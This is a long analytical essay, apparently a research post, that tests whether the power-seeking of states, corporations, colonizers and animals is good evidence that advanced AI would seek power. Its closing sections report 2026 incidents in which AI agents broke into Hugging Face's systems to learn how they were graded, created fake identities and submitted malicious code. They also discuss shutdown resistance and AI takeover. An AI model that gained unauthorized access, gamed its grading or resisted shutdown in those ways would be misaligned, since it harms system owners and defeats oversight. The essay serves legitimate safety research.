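O'Mahoney (2024) agrees in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* that a norm about territory can't adequately explain the change. Conquests have become rarer, but so have formal declarations of war and peace treaties, and other countries often refuse to recognize a war's results as legal. A norm about territory would not obviously affect declarations of war. The paper's title suggests a broader change, in which war itself lost legitimacy.

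The economic explanation is harder to assess. Land and crops were once a large part of a country's wealth, and a conqueror could take both. Modern economies depend more on skilled workers, who can leave or work badly, so an invader might expect to gain less. But Kaufman and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether modern conquests bring in more than they cost. And if states only compared profit with expense, they would have little reason to seize worthless land.

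Norms may still matter when combined with pressure from other states. Hensel, Allison and Khanani (2009), in *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, used treaties from the past two centuries to measure how widely states had accepted territorial integrity norms. General promises to respect one another's territory were associated with less conflict, and the strongest effects came from pressure by other states that had accepted the norm. Treaties that banned only violent gains were associated with more conflict, perhaps because states that already expected trouble were more eager to sign them.

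The effect may also be confined to certain countries. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) looked at the developing world, where a norm should have protected weak states most. The usual finding that fewer states died after 1945 did not hold there. Survival improved only for "territorial contenders", groups that control territory without being recognized as sovereign states. The norm was never meant to protect these groups.

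Some of the norm's supporters had little left to gain from conquest. *The Return of Conquest?* points out that by the time Woodrow Wilson was defending territorial integrity, the United States had finished expanding across the continent and had no clear ambition to take more land. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, examines cases of non-conquest in nineteenth-century imperialism, long before the present norm is supposed to have begun. Such restraint could mean little in practice. In 1856 the European powers promised to respect the Ottoman Empire's territorial integrity, but in 1881, after the empire had defaulted on its debts, a council that mostly represented European creditors began collecting some of its taxes.

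The evidence fits best with Altman's account, in which fear of war is the main thing that restrains states, and norms help by making other states readier to respond. The post-1945 record is therefore less reassuring about AI than it looks, because an AI system may have nothing comparable to fear.

### Conquest up to 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 broke the pattern of small seizures. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls it an outlier because Russia tried to capture an entire sovereign country. It warns that other powers may be tempted if Russia keeps some of the land, especially with international recognition.

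The war was still going on in December 2026, when Cecire (2026), in *Russia is Still Fighting its War Against Ukraine*, judged Russia's demands structurally unachievable. The two sides even disagreed about who held which territory. Meduza's *Zelensky says Russian delegation claimed to control parts of Donbas still held* (2026) quotes the Ukrainian president as saying that Russian officers at talks in Abu Dhabi in November insisted they had already occupied half of the part of Donbas that Ukraine in fact controlled. But Russia might gain influence without winning the war. Fried (2026), in *Chasing Yalta*, thought Russia had apparently extracted American agreement to terms that could lead to "spheres of influence" like those of 1945.

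The United States has also pressured weaker countries. In January 2026 it attacked Venezuela and bombed Caracas (Opinio Juris, *Welcome Back to the Rule of Guns and Lawyers*, 2026). It has also sought control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. A lawyer in the International Bar Association's *Greenland crisis to have significant implications for international order* fears that such pressure will make power the normal way to settle territorial disputes.

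These events are evidence against the idea that states no longer want to dominate others. They don't yet show a return to routine conquest, since Russia has failed to take Ukraine and attacking Venezuela is different from annexing it. Russia's experience may even discourage other states from trying the same.

### How a trading company came to rule India

Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. For most of the next 150 years it held a few fortified ports and depended on the goodwill of local rulers. It went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, lost, and had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a fine.

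By the 1750s the Mughal Empire was much weaker, and the Company had raised troops to fight its French rival. In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daula, captured Calcutta, where the Company had been strengthening its fort without his permission. Robert Clive retook the city. At Plassey in 1757, his army of about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, defeated a far larger one. Clive had already made a deal with one of the opposing commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his troops out of the fighting and became ruler of Bengal in return.

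The Company won another major battle in 1764, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring regions. It used the taxes to pay soldiers, who helped it gain more territory. It also supplied troops to Indian rulers for a fee and often took land from those who fell behind on payments. By the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 soldiers.

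Each step had some connection with trade. A fort protected the Company's goods, a friendly ruler protected the fort, and taxes paid for the troops who kept the ruler friendly. This looks like a clear example of instrumental convergence, in which a company seeking only profit came to need an army.

But the Company's owners often didn't want the conquests. The directors in London repeatedly told their officials to avoid wars, which were expensive, and in 1772 the Company had to ask the government for a large loan. Parliament declared in 1784 that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation", but the conquests continued. A letter could take six months to reach India, and officials there could make fortunes from war. Clive, for example, accepted gifts from Mir Jafar worth more than £200,000.

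The Chinese authorities confined European merchants to the port of Canton and made them deal with licensed Chinese traders. The Company held no territory in China, but it made large profits from tea. It therefore didn't have to rule people in Asia to trade with them, and in Bengal it took far more control than it needed for trade. It presumably accepted the restrictions in Canton because it had no means of removing them.

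The Company also kept its power after losing its original purpose, which was trade. Parliament ended its trading in 1833 but let it keep governing India until 1858, while Indian taxes paid its shareholders' dividends. However, this was Parliament's decision, and Parliament had its own reasons for wanting someone else to run India.

### The fleets that China stopped sending

Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions to South-East Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The first carried more than 27,000 men, while Columbus crossed the Atlantic in 1492 with about 90. Zheng He sought tribute and declarations of respect for the Ming emperor, and sometimes used force to get them. In Sri Lanka his men captured a hostile king and took him to China, where the emperor released him. But the expeditions founded no colonies, and the court sent no more after 1433.

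The fleets were expensive, and many officials thought them wasteful. The Mongols to the north were a more serious danger than anyone overseas, and in 1449 they captured a Chinese emperor in battle. The expeditions also depended heavily on the Yongle Emperor, who had taken the throne from his nephew and may have wanted foreign envoys at court to make his rule look legitimate. After he died in 1424, his successor stopped the voyages, and the next emperor allowed only one more.

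China clearly could have continued, so the case counts against any theory that capable agents always keep expanding. It fits the view that states seek power as a means, because the court abandoned a form of power that brought it little benefit. In 1427 it also gave up Vietnam, which it had occupied for twenty years at great expense. But the timing also fits the evolved-drive view, since policy changed when a more ambitious ruler died. His successors may have had different goals, a different taste for glory, or both.

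After China stopped sending fleets across the Indian Ocean, its rulers were still interested in power and went on fighting for land closer to home. The Ming court spent heavily on defending the northern frontier, and the Qing dynasty, which replaced the Ming in 1644, conquered Taiwan, Tibet and what is now Xinjiang.

One court could end the voyages because no other Chinese ruler could take them up. Europe had several rulers, so when the king of Portugal turned Columbus down, he could go to Spain.

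### Why Europeans became good at conquest

The economic historian Philip Hoffman explains European conquest mainly by this rivalry. By his count in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), Europeans had conquered 84 per cent of the globe by 1914. He thinks they could do it because their rulers had spent centuries in a kind of tournament, fighting one another for glory, territory and trade, and had improved their guns, ships and tactics along the way.

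In a simple version of the model, two rulers compete for a prize worth *P*. Each must pay a fixed amount *b* to have an army at all, and then decides how much effort to put into fighting. A ruler's chance of winning equals that ruler's share of the total effort. If *c* is what a unit of effort costs one ruler and *C* is the sum of that figure for both, the ruler can expect to gain

*P* × (1 − *c*/*C*)² − *b*

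Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10. If a unit of effort costs each ruler 1, each can expect to gain 100 × 0.25 − 10 = 15, so both fight. If a unit costs one ruler 3 and the other still 1, the weaker ruler can expect 100 × 0.0625 − 10 = −3.75 and stays out. The stronger ruler then takes the prize without a fight, so observers learn little about fighting.

Hoffman thinks western Europe resembled the first case. Its rulers were fairly evenly matched, could raise taxes without much political trouble, and mostly fought with gunpowder weapons, which they kept improving by copying one another. China was often closer to the second case, because it was much larger than its neighbours. Also, its most dangerous enemies were nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were less useful.

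The model is mainly about ability. It assumes that the rulers wanted war and includes their love of glory in *P*, so it can't explain why they wanted to conquer anyone. It does suggest that competition at home can make agents dangerous to third parties.

The political scientist Jason Sharman thinks such accounts exaggerate how strong Europeans were. *Empires of the Weak* (2019) points out that before the late eighteenth century Europeans overseas rarely had the large, disciplined armies that fought in Europe, and that their expeditions were small and often private. In Asia and Africa they survived mostly by deferring to powerful rulers, finding local allies and keeping to the sea, which the great land empires cared less about. Europeans also suffered defeats, as when a Moroccan army destroyed a Portuguese one in 1578, killing Portugal's king, and when the Chinese commander Koxinga expelled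 the Dutch from Taiwan in 1662. The Ottomans, Mughals and Qing were all conquering on a huge scale in the same period.

Sharman also doubts that war reliably teaches people to fight better. Leaders find it hard to tell why they won, and few of those who draw the wrong lesson disappear as a result. The two accounts partly cover different periods. Hoffman's is more convincing for the nineteenth century, when Europeans took most of Africa, but Sharman's objection seems right for the earlier period. If Europeans were not much stronger than the people they met then, most of the early record is not evidence of how an overwhelmingly superior power behaves.

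### Mexico, Peru and the wish to conquer

Cortés took the Aztec capital with the help of a large Indigenous army, although Mexico, like Peru, looks like a major exception in which a few hundred Spaniards brought down an empire. In June 1520, the Aztecs drove him out of the city, and he lost more than half of his Spanish troops. When he besieged it the next year, tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers fought beside him, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. By then, smallpox had swept through the city and killed the new Aztec ruler.

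In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in Peru. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother. An epidemic, possibly smallpox, may have started that war by killing the previous ruler and his chosen heir. Peoples who resented Inca rule then joined the Spaniards. Even so, an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

Allies and disease help to explain why the Spaniards succeeded, but not why they tried. A conquest requires both the wish and the ability. If 80 per cent of expeditions would seize a country given the chance, and 10 per cent of those are able to, then 8 per cent succeed. The same share succeeds if 10 per cent have the wish and 80 per cent of those have the ability. Successful conquests alone therefore don't show how common the wish was. Failed attempts are more informative, and there were many. Hernando de Soto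 spent three years looking for another Peru in what is now the south-eastern United States, and died there in 1542 without finding one.

So the men who went on these expeditions were very willing to conquer, but they were not typical, since most Spaniards stayed at home. Other Europeans crossed the Atlantic without conquering anyone. In the sixteenth century, fishing crews from France, Portugal and the Basque country sailed to Newfoundland every summer, dried their cod on the shore and went home. They had ships and metal tools that the local people lacked, but ruling those people would not have helped them catch more fish. Their example supports the view that goals and circumstances decide whether a stronger party takes control.

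### Territory, distance and disease

Unlike the other sources, states compete for a limited supply of territory. A company can grow by selling something new, but a state that wants more land must usually take it from someone. This could make states more aggressive than agents that want things they can produce.

Sovereign states also lack a higher authority, and disputes within a country give some idea of how much this matters. New York and New Jersey argued over Ellis Island for generations, but neither sent troops, and in 1998 the Supreme Court awarded most of the island to New Jersey. Having a higher authority seems to have changed how they pursued land without removing their desire for it.

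Colonizers often had an ideology that justified conquest. From 1513 Spanish expeditions carried a document that ordered Indigenous people to accept the authority of the Church and the Spanish crown, and threatened them with war and slavery if they refused. Spaniards sometimes read it aloud in Spanish to people who couldn't understand it. Such beliefs may have made conquest easier to consider, but they weren't necessary. The Dutch company had little interest in converting the Bandanese and treated them no better.

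Distance made it hard for superiors at home to restrain their agents abroad. In 1865 the Russian general Mikhail Chernyaev captured Tashkent against orders, and the government kept the city. Much colonial expansion happened this way, through ambitious individuals whose superiors disapproved of the risk but kept the gains. This expansion is therefore better evidence about those individuals, and about how rarely governments give back what they have gained, than about long-term plans to build an empire.

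Unequal exposure to disease was mostly a matter of luck. People in the Americas had never been exposed to smallpox or measles, and both diseases killed enormous numbers of them. In tropical Africa, Europeans were the more vulnerable group. Nearly half of the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone in the early nineteenth century died each year, mostly from malaria and yellow fever. Europeans held little of the African interior until late in the century, when quinine had made malaria less deadly. They had not obviously been less willing to conquer in Africa than in Mexico.

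## Which differences from AI all four sources share, and which belong to one

A difference from AI could undermine all four comparisons at once only if all four sources share it. Immunity to smallpox, for example, helps explain how a few hundred Spaniards conquered Mexico, but not why Standard Oil bought its competitors or why the Ngogo chimpanzees took their neighbours' land.

All four sources may share four differences from AI. Natural selection shaped them, either directly or through their human members. They survive among rivals with no controller above them. No maker can inspect and retrain them. Finally, people may cite them because they became powerful. The table shows how well each difference fits each source, and includes some differences that fewer sources share.

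| Feature | Organisms | Corporations | States | Colonizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent from natural selection | Yes, directly | Yes, through members | Yes, through members | Yes, through members |
| Rivals, and no controller above | Yes in the wild, no on farms | Partly: courts and regulators | Yes | Partly: a distant home government |
| No maker able to inspect and retrain | Yes, except that breeders select | Partly: owners can replace managers | Mostly: occupiers sometimes rebuild a state | Partly: governments can change charters |
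| Cited because they became powerful | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human members | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Profit for owners | No | Yes, if commercial | No | Chartered companies only |
| Contest for limited land | Territorial animals only | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Success measured in offspring | Yes | No | No | No |
| Help from unfamiliar diseases | Rarely | No | Rarely | In the Americas |

The partial fits are the most useful entries because they allow comparisons within a source. For example, if closely regulated firms seek power as much as unregulated ones, the lack of a controller can't be the main reason firms seek it.

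### Descent from natural selection

Natural selection is the only candidate difference from AI that all four sources share without exception. That also makes it the hardest to test, because every company and empire has had evolved members, leaving none without them to compare with Standard Oil or Rome.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Soviet breeders greatly reduced foxes' aggression towards people by selecting for tameness, so inherited motives clearly matter for one kind of hostility. China also stopped its overseas voyages soon after an unusually ambitious emperor died. But great powers in decline usually cut their commitments, which would be surprising if they wanted dominance for its own sake. Chimpanzees also saved poker chips, which they can't have evolved to want.

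The objection is also ambiguous, because natural selection gave people many goals besides any taste for dominance, such as keeping their children alive. Someone who seeks a promotion to pay for a child's medical treatment wants it only as a means to an evolved goal. If most human ambition works like this, evolution explains why people have goals, and instrumental convergence explains why those goals lead them to seek power. An AI system could then have goals, and the same reason to seek power, without having evolved.

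Descent from natural selection is the most serious of the shared differences, but it weakens the comparisons only to the extent that it gave people a desire for power itself. Conquerors and company founders usually want power both for itself and as a means to other goals, so the historical record is a poor way to find out how much of their ambition comes from each motive.

### Rivals, with nobody above them

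Having rivals is easy to confuse with having no authority that can enforce rules. States usually face both conditions, while corporations have rivals but operate under courts, regulators and tax offices.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out that many of the pressures restraining companies fall on individuals. A chief executive can go to prison regardless of the company's earnings. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, much of the benefit would go to people who had not taken the risk. The law therefore restrains companies partly by giving decision-makers interests that differ from the company's.

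Companies under such restraints still seek power, but by milder means, such as buying competitors where the law permits it and lobbying for laws that protect their managers. As in the dispute over Ellis Island, a controller seems to change how agents pursue power, and how far they go, more than whether they pursue it.

Power-seeking can also continue when rivals are few. Standard Oil kept defending its position after beating most other refiners. China is a partial exception, since it often settled for tribute from weaker neighbours. Competition also doesn't reliably produce greed. For example, viruses that could move only locally evolved restraint.

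Competition without a controller is therefore a weaker candidate than evolved motives for a difference from AI that all four sources share, and AI systems may also compete without a controller. Still, because courts and regulators restrain corporations, the corporate record is a poor guide to how far an AI system would go if neither could stop it.

### Nobody able to inspect and retrain them

AI developers can at least try to find and reduce anything like ambition in a system, which no engineer could do with Rockefeller. They can examine the system's internal workings, change how they train it and run it again.

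The advantage is less clear for inspection than for retraining. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a discussion of whether AI systems should be legal persons, notes that people can ultimately trace a corporation's decisions to human agents and shareholders, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its creators. Investigators can read a company's letters and question its staff, but they can't rerun its history repeatedly with different bonuses to see when it starts buying its competitors.

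Outsiders have occasionally reshaped one of the four sources, and power-seeking has sometimes declined. This happened with foxes and with Japan, which had conquered much of East Asia by 1942. After the war, American occupiers drafted a constitution in which Japan renounced war as a sovereign right, and Japan has not invaded another country since. But it had also lost its empire, and the United States protected it and kept troops there, so the constitution can't be the only reason.

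Even if retraining works well, its absence can't explain why the four sources seek power, because a lack of retraining can leave a motive in place but can't create one. So in the earlier worked example, this difference isn't a shared flaw that would weaken the evidence for X, the statement that goal pursuit itself produces power-seeking in any kind of agent. It affects the later step from X to AI, where the probability that advanced AI seeks power was 0.8 if X is true and 0.3 if X is false.

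If agents in general seek power, the original example gives AI a 0.8 probability of doing so too. Suppose developers' ability to retrain their systems lowers that to 0.5. Four agreeing sources with a 0.3 chance of a shared flaw then raise the overall probability that AI seeks power from 0.40 to only 0.45, compared with a rise from 0.55 to 0.68 in the original example. The sources could therefore be strong evidence about agents in general but weak evidence about agents that someone can retrain.

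### Cases that people remember because they became powerful

The remaining candidate concerns the people who choose the examples. If they start from successful conquests, they will miss rivals who failed or held back. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a catalogue of historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, includes the Battle of Hastings in 1066, where a few thousand Norman and allied troops won control of a much larger kingdom. The Norwegian king Harald Hardrada had died in battle less than three weeks earlier, after invading the north of England. King Sweyn of Denmark also claimed the English throne but didn't invade that year.

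Harald wanted England as much as William of Normandy did, so leaving him out exaggerates how often power-seeking succeeds. Leaving out Sweyn exaggerates how often rulers try to gain power, which matters more here.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how badly this kind of selection can mislead. Scholars of economic development had often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew quickly while their governments kept tight control of workers. Many concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In a much larger sample of developing countries, governments in slow-growing countries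 repressed workers just as often as those in fast-growing ones. Differences in repression accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in growth in that sample, and more repression went with slightly slower growth.

Choosing countries by region caused the same problem as choosing them by growth, because East Asian economies grew unusually fast on average. A writer who looks for evidence of power-seeking among "great powers" or "leading companies" makes the same mistake without meaning to.

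Failures also tend to be missing from the evidence. Stanford GSB (2004) describes management scholar Jerker Denrell's argument that risky strategies often lead to either great success or disaster, and that information about the disasters becomes scarce. Suppose 100 bold firms start the same size as 100 cautious ones. Ten of the bold firms grow tenfold and the other 90 go bankrupt, while every cautious firm stays the same size. The average result is the same for both groups, but someone who looked only at the survivors would find that the bold firms were ten times larger than the cautious ones.

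Even a complete list of today's countries can have survivorship bias. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, Waldner and Smith argue that data sets covering all countries are biased if the factor under study affected which countries survived. Their example is the Arabian Peninsula, where they argue that oil affected which territories became sovereign states. After correcting for this, they find that oil has a negligible effect on how long autocracies last. Similarly, states that never wanted to expand may be missing from a list because their neighbours absorbed them.

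This flaw is easier to remove than an evolved drive, because researchers can choose cases by a rule that ignores their outcomes. Several of the studies described earlier did so, at least roughly. About a quarter of the vertebrates that people introduced between Europe and North America spread, and few new American business owners wanted their businesses to grow much. Power-seeking still appears in these wider samples, but far less often than the famous cases suggest.

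A count from a random sample can be much stronger evidence than an example found by searching. As a rough illustration, suppose 30 per cent of firms seek power if X is true and 5 per cent do if it is false. A search through thousands of firms would find one like Standard Oil in either case, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 1. But if a researcher picks 20 firms at random and six seek power, that result is about 650 times more probable if X is true, assuming the firms are independent. Finding only two would be about seven times more probable if X is false, even though those two could still provide vivid examples of power-seeking.

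### Human members

Corporations, states and colonizers have human members, but nonhuman organisms don't. This difference is separate from the one about natural selection, because people bring much more than evolved drives to an organization. They also bring a conscience, a fear of prison and an interest in living in a habitable world.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* applies a standard argument for AI catastrophe to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things far beyond any individual's ability, yet few people expect them to wipe out humanity. One possible reply is that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them. AI Impacts answers that the argument about AI then has to include this difference, since otherwise it would also predict catastrophe from corporations.

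Like Carlsmith, Arbital treats an organization's human members as a restraint on it, since even tobacco companies are made up entirely of people who might refuse to let the company turn everyone into paperclips. But members can also push organizations towards power, as East India Company officials and ambitious army officers did. The record doesn't show which influence is stronger overall.

Corporations, states and colonizers are also less independent as evidence because all three are made up of people. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) illustrates the size of this effect with a simple model of several reports from one underlying source. In the model, a copied report adds nothing, and three agreeing reports are worth about 1.7 independent ones if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, or about 1.3 if it is 0.6. Nobody has measured this correlation between empires and companies,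 but three sources run by people are probably worth fewer than three independent ones.

Organisms are therefore the only check on this flaw, and a weak one, because organisms that plan also have evolved drives. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance of a flaw shared only by the three human-run sources. If organisms contribute a likelihood ratio of 3.33, the total is 10.5 and the probability of X is 0.91. If they contribute 1.125, the earlier figure for an animal that plans, the total falls to 3.5 and the probability to 0.78, which is barely higher than if all four sources shared the flaw.

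### Features found in one source

Most of the other differences cannot explain power-seeking in general, because it also occurs without them. Corporations seek profit for their owners, but universities, which have no owners, also accumulate large endowments. States compete for land, while companies can expand without taking land, by selling something new. An organism's traits last only if it leaves offspring, but states and companies seldom reproduce. Disease helped Spain in Mexico but did little for the East India Company in Bengal, where many of its own employees died young.

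A feature found in only one source can still explain the extent of power-seeking there. Cortés might have failed without smallpox, for example, and states might fight less if they didn't compete for land. But a difference from AI that belongs to only one source normally doesn't affect the rest of the argument, because it weakens the evidence from that source at most.

This rule fails when separate faults all push in the same direction. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) describe this problem for research on the causes of disease in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*. Two comparison groups may have completely different biases, but if both biases exaggerate the effect, the agreement between the groups is misleading. The paper recommends looking for methods whose biases should push in opposite directions, because agreement is then harder to attribute to bias.

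Nearly all the features that belong to only one of the four sources push it towards expansion. Investors reward companies that earn more, land gives states taxpayers and soldiers, and selection favours organisms that leave more descendants. These pressures are separate, but if most of the sources face a pressure of this kind, their agreement is weak evidence that advanced AI will seek power.

The best remedy would be a source whose peculiarities discourage power-seeking. The Franciscans are a possible example, since they took vows of poverty and rejected property even as a community. By the late thirteenth century they had large churches and libraries, which the pope legally owned so that the friars could use them without breaking their rule. They seem to have found these things useful for preaching and study, despite strong reasons to do without them. But the Franciscans were human, so their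 example can't rule out evolved motives as the cause.

The rule can also fail if several features that seem separate are the same one. Claveau and Grenier point out that El Niño could cause both an unusually warm year in the Canadian Prairies and another in eastern Europe, so the two may not be separate signs of climate change. Profit, land and offspring may be connected in a similar way, because none of them has a natural limit. If open-ended goals lead agents to seek power, the three idiosyncratic features are one shared flaw, and an AI system with a limited task might not have such goals. *Triangulation in biomedical research* describes the same problem in medical studies, where different methods can agree because they have a similar bias.

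A difference from AI that belongs to only one source weakens the joint evidence more when that source is the only one that can rule out some other flaw. Organisms are the only source without human members, so only they can test whether power-seeking depends on having human members. If their power-seeking comes entirely from selection for offspring, the comparison loses that test, even though reproduction is not a feature of the other three sources.

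### Differences that could make AI seek more power

Some differences could instead make AI harder to stop than a corporation. Arbital argues that a corporation can't think faster than its employees, because hiring more people doesn't speed up any one person's reasoning. A company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 would probably not have played much better than its best player. A machine might think faster or have a single, much larger mind, so it could act before people or companies had time to respond.

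Copying removes another restraint. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse orders. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the coup collapsed after elite troops failed to storm the Russian parliament. An AI system working with copies of itself might not have to persuade anyone. But identical systems cooperate only if they want the same outcome, and two copies that each want the highest score for themselves are rivals.

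Speed and copying matter mainly because they could make power easier to get. AI Impacts accepts that taking over the world would help with almost any goal if it took no effort or risk, but observes that it is so difficult that it would be a laughable plan for nearly all human goals. AI systems might find it easier, but whether it would be easy enough to become their best option is an empirical question.

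AI systems also lack some advantages that the human-run sources have, which AI Impacts lists as money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy. Corporations can own property in their own name, whereas AI systems generally make trades and contracts on behalf of people or companies. A system without legal rights might have to get what it wants through people, who could refuse, but it might also have more reason to gain control of them.

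### The earlier example with a smaller shared flaw

In the worked example, each source had a 0.3 chance of a separate flaw, and there was a 0.3 chance of a flaw shared by all four. Their agreement raised the probability of X from 0.5 to 0.77. With only two sources, it would still rise to 0.73.

Now keep all four sources but reduce the chance of a shared flaw to 0.1. If X is false, the probability that all four would show power-seeking is

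0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3⁴ = 0.107

The likelihood ratio rises to 9.3 and the probability of X to 0.90. The probability that AI seeks power rises from 0.68 to 0.75. With these numbers, examining the shared flaws is far more useful than collecting more sources.

The advantage depends on how often each source has a fault of its own. The table gives the probability of X for three values of that frequency.

| Chance of a separate fault in each source | Two sources, shared flaw 0.3 | Four sources, shared flaw 0.3 | Eight sources, shared flaw 0.3 | Four sources, shared flaw 0.1 |
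|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

When separate faults are very common, doubling the number of sources helps more than making a shared flaw less likely. The two help equally when the chance of a separate fault is about 0.73. Doubling the sources also helps more when a shared flaw is already improbable. If the chance of a shared flaw is 0.02 and that of a separate fault is 0.3, going from two sources to four raises the probability of X from 0.90 to 0.97. Keeping two sources and cutting the chance of the shared flaw by two-thirds raises it only to 0.91.

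But independent sources are hard to find. A fifth empire would be made up of evolved organisms, as the other four are, and so would many new kinds of agent. The argument for examining shared flaws therefore seems sound unless nearly every source has a serious flaw of its own.

Suppose the original 0.3 chance of a shared flaw combines a 0.2 chance that evolved drives explain everything, a 0.1 chance that the choice of famous cases does, and a 0.05 chance that competition does. If these are independent, the chance that at least one applies is 0.32. Careful sampling and historical comparison might rule out the last two, but the 0.2 chance of a shared flaw from evolved drives would remain, and X would reach only 0.83. Lowering that chance further, to 0.1, would probably require studying agents that didn't evolve.

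Such an investigation could also weaken the argument. The four sources' agreement itself makes a shared flaw more likely, raising its probability from 0.3 to 0.46 in the original example. If researchers then found out for certain whether the flaw was present, there would be a 46 per cent chance of their finding it, which would lower the probability of X back to 0.5. If they found no flaw, the probability of X would rise to 0.99.

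More agreement sometimes makes a conclusion less likely. In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues model a police line-up in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. If the line-up is biased, they pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely and there is a 1 per cent chance of such bias, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95 per cent certain. If the chance of bias is one in ten thousand, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues compare this with a rule in ancient Jewish law that acquitted a defendant whom the judges unanimously found guilty.

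More agreement can make X less probable with the four sources too. Suppose each source seeks power with probability 0.8 if X is true, while a shared flaw still makes power-seeking certain. The probability of X then falls from 0.674 after three agreeing sources to 0.657 after four and 0.56 after ten.

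## Whether AI systems have the features in dispute

One of the four shared differences, the preference for famous cases, is a fault in how people choose examples, so an AI system can't have or lack it. The other three are features of the agents themselves: descent from natural selection, rivals with no authority over them, and no maker able to retrain them. Researchers can now look for each of these three features in existing AI systems.

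For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) searched the literature and interviewed six AI researchers, none of them sceptical about the risk. The theoretical case for power-seeking seemed fairly strong, but the empirical evidence was weak. A few simple agents had sought power in toy environments, but no AI system had convincingly done so in the real world. Hadshar suggested, as one explanation, that the models of the time were not capable or goal-directed enough. If so, better evidence should have appeared as models improved.

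### The incidents of 2026

Some AI systems have gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. Anthropic reported in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a public software site in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

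These incidents fit the definition of power-seeking, since the agents took control of things they had no permission to use and that the task shouldn't have required. But they seem to have used the access only for the immediate task, which is very different from building up power for later. The agents were also being tested on hacking, and an agent told to break into one computer is more likely than most to break into another. The Claude models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking.

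Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize security more. They note that the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But poor security better explains why the agents succeeded than why they tried.

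### Human motives without evolution

A language model starts as a program that predicts the next word in a very large amount of text, most of it written by people. Representing what a hostage or an ambitious politician wants helps the program predict what that person will say next. Later training turns the program into an assistant with a fairly steady character, but this training builds on what the program learned from the text. A model might therefore resist shutdown because people in books resist death, even though natural selection never gave it a fear of dying.

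Cameron Tice and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2026 by training fairly small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. Text can therefore pass on dispositions, but these documents were about AI. The equivalent experiment on human ambition would require removing most of history and literature from the training text.

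Hadshar warned that models might express a desire for power merely because their training text contains similar statements. The same caution applies to reassuring statements. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that capable models won't pursue a badly stated goal regardless of the harm.

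Knowing that an act is wrong may not prevent it, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goal. Researchers examined its internal workings and found signs that it recognized these actions as transgressive while taking them.

Imitation and means-end reasoning predict different behavior when the usefulness of power changes. A model that resists shutdown only to finish its task should stop resisting once the task is done, even if no one will ever switch it on again. A model that imitates frightened people might still resist, especially if the shutdown is permanent.

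Agents that were not trained on human writing provide another check. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple pricing programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that undercut them. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which language models divided up markets without being told to. The models may have been imitating human businesses, but the pricing programs show that the reward alone could have been enough to produce this behavior.

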